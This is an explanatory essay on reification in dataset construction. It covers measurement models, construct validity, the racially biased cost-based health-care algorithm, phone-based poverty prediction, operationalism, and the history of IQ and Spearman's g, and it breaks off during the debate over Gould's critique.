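# Reification in dataset construction: how intelligence, gender and race become measured categories

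## What reification means and where it can enter a dataset

Reification is the mistake of treating an abstract concept as if it were a concrete thing that exists independently of how people defined and measured it. People who build datasets encounter it constantly, because a dataset is usually a table, and every cell in a table needs a definite value. Machine learning researchers train and test models on these tables, so the mistake can carry over into the models.

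One row of an invented dataset about people lists IQ 112, gender F and race "Asian". It isn't obvious what each entry records, even though all three look as solid as a date of birth.

The score of 112 means that someone took a particular test on a particular day, and a scoring table converted their answers into a number on a scale where the average is 100. It isn't a direct measurement of intelligence. The person may have picked the F on a form with two options, a clerk may have copied it from a passport, or a stranger may have guessed it from a photograph, and the letter would be the same in each case. "Asian" means that the person or a stranger chose the closest item on a list that somebody else wrote. Ciston's *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* describes columns in general as the results of decisions by a dataset's creators and users, never as given by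 default.

### The word

"Reification" comes from the Latin *res*, "thing", and *facere*, "to make". Dictionary.com dates its first use in English to 1845–50, and Vandenberghe's *Reification: History of the Concept* says it became a technical term in the 1860s. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the error its other common name, the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", in *Science and the Modern World* (1925).

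Whitehead was writing about physics. Since the seventeenth century, physicists had pictured matter as being at a definite place and instant, in a sense that requires no reference to any other place or time. Whitehead thought this picture was a very abstract logical construction that people had mistaken for the most concrete fact about nature. He called the error "accidental", meaning that the intellect doesn't have to make it.

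He did not object to using the abstraction, though. He praised the seventeenth-century scheme for its "astounding efficiency" in organising research, and almost immediately called it unbelievable. So a concept can be extremely useful even when the people using it are wrong about what sort of thing it is. This matters for datasets because people usually defend a questionable column by saying that it works.

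The word "reification" has two other uses. In the Marxist tradition, it is the process by which social relations under capitalism take on the form of objective properties of things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lukács. In computer science, it is a neutral term for turning an implicit idea about a program into an explicit object that the program can work with.

### From a concept to a column

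*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) introduces computer scientists to the terms social scientists use to describe measurement. A *construct* is an abstract attribute, such as intelligence or poverty, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer. *Operationalisation* is the procedure that turns a construct into recorded data, for example through a test, a survey question or a rule for labellers. Jerone Andrews, a research scientist at Sony AI, gives a typical case in AIhub's *Interview with Jerone Andrews* (2024). Images from the internet rarely come with information about the race of the people in them, so a curator who wants to record race may label skin tone instead.

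A *measurement model* is the set of stated assumptions that links the construct to the recorded values. Even height needs one. Suppose someone measures the same person many times with a ruler. Jacobs and Wallach write the *n*th measurement as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error on that attempt. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of the measurements closes in on h as they pile up. But that "if" can fail. On dating websites men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging won't remove errors that all lean the same way, and here the size of the lean depends on gender.

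Socioeconomic status is harder to measure because no instrument measures it directly. The simplest model uses income as a stand-in. If s is status, i is true income and î is recorded income, the model assumes that s = i and î = i, so s = î. Under these assumptions, a table's "income" column can be renamed "socioeconomic status" without changing any of its numbers.

The data don't require those assumptions. A modeller could just as well relate income to status by i = 4s². An artist with a lot of wealth and a low income has a higher status than s = i would suggest. Income can also be difficult to record properly. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that totalled claimants' pay over a rolling one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits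 as a result.

If the modeller writes these assumptions down, other people can check them. Jacobs and Wallach complain that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing, which leaves no way to look for a mismatch between them.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different annotators, give the same result. One statistical model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with over 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a measurement as a measurement of the named construct. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight every morning is reliable, but its readings have little validity as measurements of fitness.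 Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree. Researchers assess it by checking, for instance, whether the scores agree with well-tested measures of the same construct and whether they are also affected by something they shouldn't be.

A *natural kind*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), is a grouping that follows divisions in nature, regardless of what people want or do. Gold is a standard example because all gold shares an atomic structure, which explains its colour and softness. The category "shoes under $100" is not a natural kind because it reflects only a shopper's budget.

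*Ground truth* is the machine learning term for the labels that researchers treat as correct when they train or score a model. If four out of five people label a photograph "female", the dataset may record "female", and a model that outputs "male" is then counted as wrong, even if the person in the photograph would have answered "male". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels on which everyone agrees.

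### The warning to dataset curators

In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024), Dora Zhao, Jerone Andrews, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and Alice Xiang applied this vocabulary to dataset construction and named reification as one of the hazards. The paper won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

The paper is mostly about the word "diverse". The team searched the main venues in computer vision, language processing, fairness and machine learning for papers published up to September 2022, and kept those whose abstracts contained both a word like "diverse" or "bias" and a word like "dataset" or "annotation". That left 135 image and text datasets, all presented as more diverse in some way. The team then examined how each one was created, from motivation to release.

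Dataset creators explicitly justified the need for diverse data in only 52.9% of the datasets. They said little or nothing about the limits of their collection method in 74.8%, gave specifics on quality control in 56.3%, and gave important details about annotation, such as how annotators were trained or paid, in 36.8%. Even plain words were used inconsistently. Creators described several datasets as having images from diverse weather conditions, but one sorted weather into nine categories and another into three.

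These numbers are limited evidence about reification. The sample contains only datasets that advertised their diversity, so the percentages don't describe datasets in general. The 52.9% is the share of creators who explained why they wanted diversity, not the share who defined it. The survey does show that many curators in this group left readers to guess what their central term meant or what weaknesses their method had. Such omissions make reification easy, but the survey did not measure how often it occurred.

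The habit has continued since the survey period, at least in a neighbouring field. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for large language models and found that definitions were often missing or contested. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), this was true of more than half of them.

Zhao and colleagues ask curators to reflect, before collecting or releasing data, on whether they are about to treat an abstract concept as something concrete. They give three examples. People use IQ test scores to represent intelligence. Casting gender as binary reaffirms the norm that there are two genders. Using racial categories may unintentionally endorse the fallacy that racial groups are natural rather than social. They also note that the racial categories in the US census, which machine learning datasets often borrow, have changed significantly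 over the years. The same person might therefore be assigned a different race category depending on the decade.

### Three complaints under one word

"Reification" covers at least three separate complaints, and these examples don't all illustrate the same one. A reply to one complaint can leave the others unanswered.

One complaint is that the concept has no single referent. People may mean quite different things by "intelligence", and if so, the column doesn't measure any one thing. Jacobs and Wallach make this case for fairness, which they call essentially contested because it has several meanings, some of them conflicting, and which one applies depends on the context. A better instrument can't solve this problem, so the curator has to choose a meaning and state it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this choice is a decision about values.

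Critics may also accept that a concept is clear enough but object that the measure doesn't capture it. For example, income leaves out part of socioeconomic status. This is an ordinary empirical criticism that evidence can settle, or at least help settle.

Wallach and colleagues separate these two disputes by putting an explicit definition between the concept and the instrument. Suppose a team wants to measure how much text demeaning to social groups a language model produces. It first decides which groups and which patterns of language count, such as equating a group with an animal, and only then has people count those patterns in the outputs. A critic who points out that the list omits common slurs is disputing the definition. If the critic objects instead that the annotators missed half the animal comparisons, the team needs to improve the counting but can keep the definition.

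The remaining complaint is that people read social categories as natural. This can happen even when nobody objects to the concept or the measure. For example, a dataset might include a column for nationality, copied from passports. Everyone knows what nationality means, and a passport is about as good a measure of it as exists. Yet nationality exists only because states do, and a researcher who looked for a biological basis for being Belgian would be reifying it, even with flawless data. Ciston describes this process, in which categories come to look "dominant and naturalized".

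The IQ example mostly raises the first two complaints, about what intelligence is and whether the test measures it. The race example is mainly about treating social groups as natural ones. Binary gender raises both kinds of problem, since allowing only two values can describe the people in the data poorly and make a convention look like a fact of nature. Evidence bears on each complaint differently. If the person in the invented row retook the test and scored 112 again, that would be evidence that the test is reliable, but it would leave open whether "intelligence" has one meaning.

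### Is it a fallacy at all?

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, doubts that treating an abstraction as concrete is a fault, since it happens throughout science. We say that gravity pulls objects down, and we mark a point on an object as its centre of mass. Gravity, motivation and intelligence are all hypothetical constructs, meaning explanatory factors that nobody observes directly. If reifying were always a fallacy, the fallacy would occur in physics as well as psychology. Burden therefore uses "reify" to mean creating a construct, partly to remove the word's stigma.

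Burden gives two main tests for whether a construct deserves reification: whether people share an understanding of what it means, and whether it has construct validity. He puts particular weight on how well the construct predicts future results. He also requires that the measure work on the population being studied. A dog would score zero on a well-validated human intelligence test, partly because it can't read, and we would learn very little about the dog from that score.

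Much of this seems right. Vandenberghe, who doesn't reject the concept, concedes that in sociology the charge of reification is "almost inevitable", because scholars don't agree on what is ultimately real and anyone can accuse anyone else of it. A curator can use Burden's tests to decide which column to worry about, but not a charge that fits every concept in science.

The comparison with gravity is a demanding one, however. In Whitehead's account, Newton in effect defined force by its effect on the motion of bodies, and it remained to be seen whether force defined this way would lead to simple quantitative laws. It did, first for gravitation and then across astronomy and engineering. Any construct in a dataset could be justified in the same way, but few have a comparable record, and pointing out that gravity is also a construct doesn't substitute for one.

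In Burden's reply, shared meaning addresses the worry about referents and validity addresses the worry about measures, but neither helps much when people take social categories for natural ones. A race column could pass both tests. Its users might agree on what the labels mean, and the labels might predict socioeconomic status quite well, a link that Jacobs and Wallach attribute to structural racism. The column would then be a valid measure of something, and useful to anyone studying discrimination. A reader who took it as a measure of natural divisions among human beings would still be mistaken, and the good predictions would make the mistake harder to notice. So besides asking whether a construct is valid, one has to ask what it validly measures.

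Where reification can enter a dataset depends on how people turned the concept into data. Someone chooses a stand-in for the concept, and the stand-in may take over the concept's name, as income did above. Where there are many scores, someone combines them into one number. IQ is such a number, and Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* attacked it as reification. AI developers now do much the same with their systems' test results. For gender and race, someone fixes the list of permitted categories, and later readers may mistake those categories for natural ones. Annotators then apply the labels, and when they disagree, a rule determines which label is recorded. Other people later reuse the labels for other purposes, sometimes to make decisions about the people the labels describe.

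## How a convenient stand-in takes the name of the concept

Turning a concept into a column starts with choosing something to record. A hospital that wants to find the patients who need the most care has no column for need. It does record the cost of each patient's care, and care for sicker people usually costs more, so an analyst uses cost. After a while, people start calling the cost column "need".

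A simple measurement model shows what this change of name assumes:

recorded value = loading × construct + other influences + error

The loading is how much the recorded value rises when the construct rises by one unit. "Other influences" covers anything else that systematically raises or lowers the recorded value, such as how far a patient lives from a clinic. Error is the random variation that remains, such as from a mistyped bill.

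Someone who treats cost as need has set the loading to 1 and dropped both other influences and error. If the true loading is the same for everyone, setting it to 1 only fixes the units and does little harm. Dropping the error is often tolerable for averages, though it can be unfair to a particular patient. Assuming that there are no other influences is usually the most dangerous. Influences that are the same for everyone shift all the values equally and leave the ranking unchanged, but if they differ between people, the ranking partly reflects something other than need.

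Suppose two patients have the same need, 10, and there is no error. The first has full access to care and costs 10. The second lives far from a clinic, gets 70% as much care, and costs 7, so the "other influences" in the equation come to −3. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone whose cost is at least 8, only the first patient gets it. The second would qualify only with a need of about 11.4 (8 ÷ 0.7), while someone with full access qualifies at 8. Patients with the poorer access therefore have to be 43% needier to get the same help.

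(Strictly, it would be better to say that the second patient has a loading of 0.7. With a need of 20 the shortfall would be 6, not 3. An equation with a single loading for everybody already assumes that the measure works the same way for everybody.)

A model that predicted costs of 10 and 7 for these patients would be perfectly accurate. Its developers would see no sign of trouble, because they'd be checking its predictions against the cost column.

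### The health-care algorithm

Something similar happened in American hospitals. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these tools. Unlike most outsiders, they could see its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted.

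The software took a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicted the patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital used this prediction as a score for health needs. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not track need equally well in both groups. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same scores, Black patients also had more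 severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

To measure the effect on admissions, the team simulated a fairer rule. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Still, the software predicted spending well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the team suggests that other barriers explain this gap, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system. The Black patients were in the same position as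 the second patient in the example.

A count of chronic conditions is also a stand-in, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, which suggests that the count missed more of their illnesses. If so, the true gap would be wider.

The team then tested how much the choice of column affected the results. They trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only what each model predicted. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The figure was 21.0% for avoidable costs, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. The models otherwise performed fairly similarly. They differed most in finding expensive patients, with the top 3% accounting for 16.5% of all costs under the cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions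 model.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, at equal scores, by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

Predicting cost made sense, since saving money is one aim of these programmes and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted it. The mistake was to read predicted spending as a measure of need. Doctors could look at each patient's records, but they did little to correct this. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

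### Tests that could have caught it

Jacobs and Wallach use this case to show what goes wrong when people treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing. Computer scientists mostly judge a model by how well it predicts records it hasn't seen. A model of cost can pass that test easily even if cost is the wrong thing to predict. Jacobs and Wallach recommend seven checks of construct validity from the social sciences, several of which would have exposed the problem.

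A measure has *face validity* if its measurements look plausible. Cost would probably pass this test, since people with enormous medical bills usually are ill. A measure has *content validity* if it captures the whole concept and nothing else. Even before anyone runs a model, it is clear that cost fails this test, because spending depends on access to care as well as health.

Comparing a measure with established ones tests its *convergent validity*, but the comparison can mislead if all the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach's example is COMPAS, a tool American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, a definition that includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but that agreement would be poor evidence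 that any of them measured crime.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that cost also picks up something it shouldn't, a failure of *discriminant validity*. They point out that only 18% of the patients whom the health-care software selected were Black, even though Black Americans have worse health on average. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and so were overrepresented among those selected.

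The better evidence comes from *predictive validity*, the extent to which a measure predicts relevant things that its designers didn't build into it. Black and White patients with equal predicted costs should have had similar health, but they did not. The closely related *hypothesis validity* is the extent to which the measurements support substantive claims about the concept, such as the claim that people of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health.

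Finally, *consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measurements. Jacobs and Wallach follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in counting this as validity, although a thermometer doesn't become less accurate when someone uses it for a bad purpose. Their reason is that the consequences of using a measure also shape how people understand the concept. If a hospital spends long enough giving extra help to the patients with the highest "need" scores, its staff may come to think of need as whatever earns a high score.

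### Predicting "poverty" from phone records

Governments and aid agencies want to know where poor people live, but a national household survey typically costs more than $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months. Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, tried to get similar information from phone records in Rwanda. In a four-week phone survey that cost $12,000, they asked 856 subscribers to the country's largest network about their housing and possessions. They combined the answers into a wealth index and trained a model to predict it from each person's calls, texts and movements. Then they applied the model to 1.5 million other subscribers.

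For individuals, the predicted index correlated with the surveyed one at *r* = 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match, so the model accounted for a little under half of the variation between people. When the team averaged its predictions within each of Rwanda's 30 districts and compared them with a government survey of 12,792 households, the correlation was 0.916. Averages are easier to predict because individual errors cancel out, and the team acknowledges that large differences between town and country explain part of the match.

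Blumenstock and colleagues wrote that phone data could "predict the poverty and wealth of individual subscribers". Mussgnug, in *AI Operationalism*, points out that this prediction is several steps removed from poverty. The government survey, part of the international Demographic and Health Surveys programme, represents a household's economic position with an index of its assets. The phone survey approximated that index with fewer questions, and the model approximated the phone survey. The correlation of 0.916 is evidence that the model's estimates match the government's index, but not that the index measures poverty.

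Mussgnug doubts that the index is a good measure for this purpose. He argues that poverty has no single core, and that being poor in Berlin is different from being poor in sub-Saharan Africa. The index records things like housing, televisions and cars, which people don't usually gain or lose quickly, yet developers promote these models as a way to get frequent updates. It also isn't comparable between countries or over time. Development agencies use the index fairly rarely, but machine learning researchers use it constantly. Mussgnug thinks this is mainly because it's freely available and easier than income or consumption to predict from phone records and satellite images.

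He is slightly unfair to Blumenstock and colleagues, who use the term "wealth index" repeatedly and describe how they built it. He writes that they mention it once and don't explain what it contains. They also found that phone data from 2009 matched the government's 2010 survey better than the government's 2007 survey did, so their method could pick up some change within three years. One use they propose for the index is deciding who should receive aid, and he is right that they don't argue it is the right guide for that.

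### Naivety, strategy or making do

The usual explanation for this habit is that machine learning researchers haven't learned to separate a concept from its measure. Jacobs and Wallach say that measurement modelling has never had much of a role in computer science. If that explanation is right, better training should fix the habit.

Mussgnug thinks the habit persists partly because it's useful. Policymakers want to reduce poverty, so a model described as predicting "poverty" sounds relevant to them. If researchers said it predicted an asset index, they would first have to explain why the index matters. He doesn't accuse anyone of planning this, and he allows that carelessness plays a part.

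Mussgnug argues first that researchers conflate poverty with its measure most often when they use the asset index, which is convenient but whose relevance is hardest to defend, and less often when they use measures that development experts designed deliberately. He also argues that avoiding the conflation would take almost no expertise, since a researcher who knows nothing about theories of poverty can still write "we predict the wealth index". Researchers who don't write this must therefore either be unaware that a concept differs from its measure, which he finds hard to believe, or benefit from the looser wording.

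The first argument isn't very strong. Mussgnug gives examples but no count, and a researcher who doesn't think much about measurement might both pick the convenient index and call it poverty. The second is better, but it leaves out ordinary shorthand. People say that a thermometer measures the weather without being ignorant or strategic. Showing that a habit is useful also doesn't show that people keep it up *because* it's useful. Evidence that editors and funders prefer papers that say "poverty" would help show that.

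*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives some direct evidence about what practitioners know. It draws on interviews in late 2023 with 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. The interviewers asked each one how they had chosen what to predict in a past project, then gave them an imaginary project to reason about, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk".

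The data scientists generally started from the data they had and tried one target after another, rather than first defining a concept and then collecting data to measure it. Guerdan and colleagues call this *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with whatever is at hand. The interviewees wanted a target that was valid, but also predictable, simple, cheap, and usable in other places. They borrowed targets from earlier projects, combined several outcomes into one, adjusted definitions, swapped one outcome for another, or predicted a cheap substitute and checked it against a better measure.

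One interviewee set out to predict "health complications" of diabetes and began with heart disease. Heart disease proved hard to predict, so they switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already in the data. Both are complications of diabetes, so the project's description could stay the same even though its target had changed. The interviewee knew this was a weakness and accepted it because the aim was to demonstrate a method. They said they would worry more about it in a clinic.

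Others were stricter. One interviewee was building a model to flag undiagnosed coeliac disease. It predicted test results well, but doctors had only tested patients who already looked ill, and the model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic. The team couldn't find a way round this and dropped the project.

These people did think about validity, even if they didn't use the textbook terms. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive accuracy, and one wouldn't continue with a project unless the model scored at least 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing. Nobody had a similar cut-off for validity, so when accuracy and validity conflicted, they usually compromised on validity.

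The sample is small and probably makes the profession look better than it is. Guerdan and colleagues recruited interviewees from their own professional networks and required experience or graduate training in education or health. They also didn't study how the interviewees described their targets in publications, which is Mussgnug's main subject. The interviews still make simple ignorance a less convincing explanation, but they don't show that people use a concept's name strategically. A data scientist can know that the target is imperfect, settle for it because it's what the data allow, and keep using the name the project started with. Training would do little to change this unless employers and reviewers also demanded evidence of validity.

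### Could the measure simply be the concept?

All these criticisms assume that need or poverty is more than any one way of measuring it. *Operationalism* is the doctrine, or practice, of letting a concept mean no more than one way of measuring it. If operationalism is right, a stand-in can't fail to match the concept, because there's nothing else for it to match.

The doctrine comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains, he had a practical reason to worry about measurement, because the existing gauges broke down when he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. He was also impressed by Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, but no one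 had specified how to tell. Bridgman thought they would have avoided the confusion if they had asked what operations gave the word "simultaneous" its meaning.

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. We can measure a football pitch with a ruler, but not the distance to a star, for which astronomers need different methods and a good deal of theory. He inferred that the two kinds of length are different concepts and strictly should have different names, though scientists may keep one name for convenience if the methods give the same results wherever both apply.

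The best philosophical defence of equating a concept with its measure is that doing so gives a disputed word a definite meaning and forces people to state exactly what they did. The psychologist Edwin Boring equated the two when he wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test.

The standard objection to operationalism is that it would split science into a vast number of unconnected concepts. If each procedure defines its own concept, then the Rwandan phone survey and the government's household survey measured two different things, and neither could be a better measure of poverty than the other. Nobody could improve a measure of poverty either, since a new questionnaire would measure a different concept. Bridgman himself later said that reducing meaning to operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and most philosophers and psychologists now regard the doctrine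 as extreme.

But even if Bridgman had been right, his view wouldn't have supported the renaming, because he wanted separate names for separate operations. He would have called the hospital's column "next year's medical spending" and the Rwandan one "asset index, phone version". Someone who calls these columns "need" and "poverty" is relying on the ordinary meanings of those words to make the results matter. They can't then switch to the operational meaning when a critic asks whether the column measures poverty.

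A milder version avoids most of this. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that the early psychologists who called themselves operationalists were adopting working definitions so that experiments could begin, and expected to revise them, rather than defining what their concepts meant. Mussgnug thinks machine learning researchers could reasonably do the same in new areas of research, provided they do it openly and provisionally. He quotes Pokhriyal and Jacques (2017), who state that "poverty" in their paper refers to a particular international index. This is an improvement because readers can decide whether the index suits their purposes. But it only works for people who read that sentence, and an official who sees only a map labelled "poverty" will take the word in its usual sense.

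## How many test scores become one number called intelligence

The hospital had only one column to rename, medical costs. An intelligence test gives ten or more scores, one for each kind of puzzle, and a psychologist has to combine them before anyone can call the result "intelligence". The combined number might only summarise the scores, or it might measure something in the person that produced them, a question that didn't come up with medical costs.

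### From puzzles to an IQ

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is one of the most widely used intelligence tests. Its Hungarian version has 15 subtests, which Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) list in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*. People explain what words mean in one subtest, copy patterns with blocks in another, and repeat strings of digits in a third.

Forty correct answers on a vocabulary test mean nothing by themselves, so a test's publisher first gives it to a sample of the population, called the norm sample. The Hungarian sample had 1,112 people and matched the national census in age, gender, education and region. When someone later takes the test, the tester looks up where each of their subtest scores falls among people of the same age, adds up these positions for the main subtests, and converts the total to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard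 deviation of 15. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) In symbols,

IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations between the person's total and the average for their age. The IQ of 112 in the invented row from the start means that z is 0.8, which puts the person above roughly 79% of people their age.

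An IQ is therefore a position within a group, not an amount of anything. Someone with an IQ of 112 doesn't have 12% more intelligence than someone with 100. If all Hungarians became better at the puzzles and the publisher tested a new norm sample, the average IQ would still be 100.

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the ancestor of these tests for a much narrower purpose, which was to decide which children belonged in the special schools French officials were planning for those who couldn't keep up. Doctors mostly relied on parents, who might exaggerate a child's abilities to keep the child in the ordinary school, or coach the child to fail to get free board in an institution. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, proposed testing the child directly. An examiner spent at most 20 minutes on a series of short tasks of increasing difficulty,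 then compared the child with normal children of the same age. The easiest task was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and another was to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood.

Binet wanted to describe only the child's present state, and he left open what had caused it and whether it would improve. He wrote that the scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence", because nobody can lay intellectual qualities side by side as they can lengths, so it could only rank people. But he immediately added that for practical purposes a ranking was equivalent to a measure, and he thought he had separated natural intelligence from schooling. People who later treated the score as a quantity ignored his warning, though they could also quote him in support.

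### Spearman's table

A year earlier, the psychologist Charles Spearman had published *General Intelligence* (1904), which asked how closely different abilities go together. At a preparatory school with 33 boys, he compared exam results in four subjects, adjusted for age, with musical talent and with the ability to tell two notes apart. He got these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
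|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

All of the correlations are positive. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in test after test, and they call it the *positive manifold*. One might have expected some of the correlations to be negative, because time spent on Latin can't be spent on the piano.

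Spearman also noticed that the numbers almost always get smaller towards the right and towards the bottom. He explained this by supposing that one general factor, which psychologists now call *g*, affects every score, and that each score also depends on a factor specific to that test:

score on test i = aᵢ × g + specific factorᵢ

The number aᵢ is the test's loading on g. If g and every test score have a standard deviation of 1, and the specific factors are uncorrelated with g and with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, aᵢ × aⱼ.

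If this is right, the ratio of French's correlation with a third subject to English's correlation with the same subject should be the same whichever third subject we choose, because that subject's loading cancels out. In the table, the ratio is 1.06 for classics, 1.05 for maths, 1.20 for pitch and 1.12 for music. These values are fairly steady for a sample of 33 boys, especially as the pitch and music figures come from only the 22 who took music lessons.

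g is a *latent variable*, meaning an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from correlations among observed scores. Spearman was well aware of the temptation to turn it into an object. He wrote that "thingness" might be an "indispensable crutch for popular thought" but had no place in natural science. He attributed the correlations to a common function "or group of Functions", and put off the question of what it was mentally. Yet he also concluded that "there really exists a something" that he could provisionally call general intelligence, and he hoped that examiners would use it to help choose people to command troops and run provinces. So the reification that later critics complained about is in the original paper, alongside a warning against it.

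### Moving the axes

A common way to compress a table of scores is to find its *first principal component*. This is a weighted sum of the scores, with the weights chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible from person to person. The size of the weights is limited, because larger weights alone would make the sum vary more. If all the tests correlate positively, all the weights are positive, and the component looks like a measure of doing well in general. For Spearman's six measures, it accounts for about 68% of the total variance.

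Every table of test scores has a first principal component, so finding one isn't a discovery. Even ten unrelated tests have one, and it accounts for 10% of the variance. A first component's importance depends on how much of the variance it explains and whether there is any reason to prefer it to other ways of describing the same scores.

Suppose four tests come in two pairs. Vocabulary correlates with reading at 0.6, and arithmetic correlates with number series at 0.6, but any verbal test correlates with any number test at only 0.3. The first component is a general axis on which all four tests load equally. The second is a contrast between verbal and number tests. Since each test's position depends on two numbers, one can plot the tests as points on a sheet of paper, with the two components as the axes. Then one can leave the points where they are and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

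| | General axis | Contrast axis | Verbal axis | Number axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Reading | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Arithmetic | 0.74 | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Number series | 0.74 | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Share of variance | 55% | 25% | 40% | 40% |

Both pairs of axes account for 80% of the variance, and they imply the same correlations between the tests. For vocabulary and arithmetic, the original axes give 0.74 × 0.74 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.30, and the rotated ones give 0.88 × 0.17 + 0.17 × 0.88 = 0.30. But the rotated axes represent a verbal ability and a number ability, with no general axis.

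The American psychologist Louis Thurstone did this with real tests in the 1930s. He preferred axes that run close to clusters of tests, so that each test loads heavily on one or two factors and hardly at all on the others. He called this arrangement "simple structure". His analysis seemed to replace g with several "primary" abilities, such as verbal ability and word fluency.

### Gould's charge

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist who had used factor analysis in his early research, made rotation central to his argument in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He blamed the misuse of mental tests on two fallacies, reification and hereditarianism, but he didn't object to testing as such, and he called the mathematics of factor analysis "unassailable". He defined reification here as the notion that intelligence, a "nebulous, socially defined concept", might be a thing with a location in the brain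 and a definite degree of heritability, and that a single number could measure it and so rank everyone.

Gould argued that factor analysis couldn't show that g is an entity. Correlations don't reveal their causes, and g is as consistent with some people being born cleverer as with some having better schools, more food and more books at home. g also disappeared when Thurstone rotated the axes, although no information was lost. Gould questioned how g could be an entity if it was only one of many possible ways to place an axis.

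John Carroll, who spent much of his career studying the structure of cognitive abilities, replied in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (1995). He agreed that factors aren't things, but he thought that factor analysts already knew this and that any who didn't were wrong. A factor is a dimension along which people vary, and naming it with a noun doesn't make it a physical object. Researchers need other evidence to test whether it causes anything. Factor analysis also doesn't address heredity, which is a matter for behavioural genetics.

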